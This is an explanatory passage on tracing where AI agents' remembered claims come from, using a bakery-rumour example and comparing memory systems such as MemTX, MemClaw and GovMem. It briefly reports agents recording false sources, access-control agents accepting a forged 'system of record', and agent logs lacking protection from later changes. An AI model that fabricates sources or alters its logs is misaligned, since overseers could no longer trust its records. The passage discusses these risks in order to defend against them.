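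A program could avoid relying on agents by entering every record in the prompt as a parent of the agent's next output. If Ruth's prompt held the rumour, a recipe and the price of flour, her next remark would descend from all three, and withdrawing the recipe would also withdraw the remark. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what influenced an output from what supports it. A false memory can cause an action without justifying it. A complete log establishes what influenced an output, but someone still has to judge what supports it.

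An agent could also record a false source for a claim. Access-control agents in Kwon's tests accepted a forged "system of record" as readily as a plain statement. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents' evidence and actions and found that few reported protection against later changes to the logs. No benchmark in their catalogue tested the whole chain from source to final action.

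When the links from a claim to its source are missing, similarity in wording or meaning is a poor substitute. A filter based on similarity misses reworded copies and merges the reports of honest witnesses who agree. It can also reject a correction, as MemClaw's can.

Strict rules also lose true claims. MemTX withdraws a belief if any of its ancestors is withdrawn, even if another parent is sound. If the baker's assistant had told Pia that the bakery was closing for a week in August, and she had saved this in the same record as Omar's rumour, the correction would remove both. Saving the claims separately would protect the true one, but a model that condenses conversations may merge them. GovMem avoids some of these losses by sending doubtful claims to people.

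Tracking lineage also takes up storage, because withdrawn records must be kept for anyone to trace what came from them. Four of the eight records in the notebook are now withdrawn. Checking also uses extra text as the system runs. With three of the five models, MemTX used up to 14% more text than the other methods.

The loss of privacy may matter more. The links show who told whom, and the notebook preserves Ruth's mistake after she has taken it back. If she asks for her entries to be deleted, Omar's rumour loses its recorded source and looks like first-hand news. Keeping an empty record in place of her guess would preserve the link, but would still show that Omar had heard something from her. Restoring an old copy of the store could also bring back text that somebody had asked to erase, a conflict that Lin and colleagues note in their security survey.
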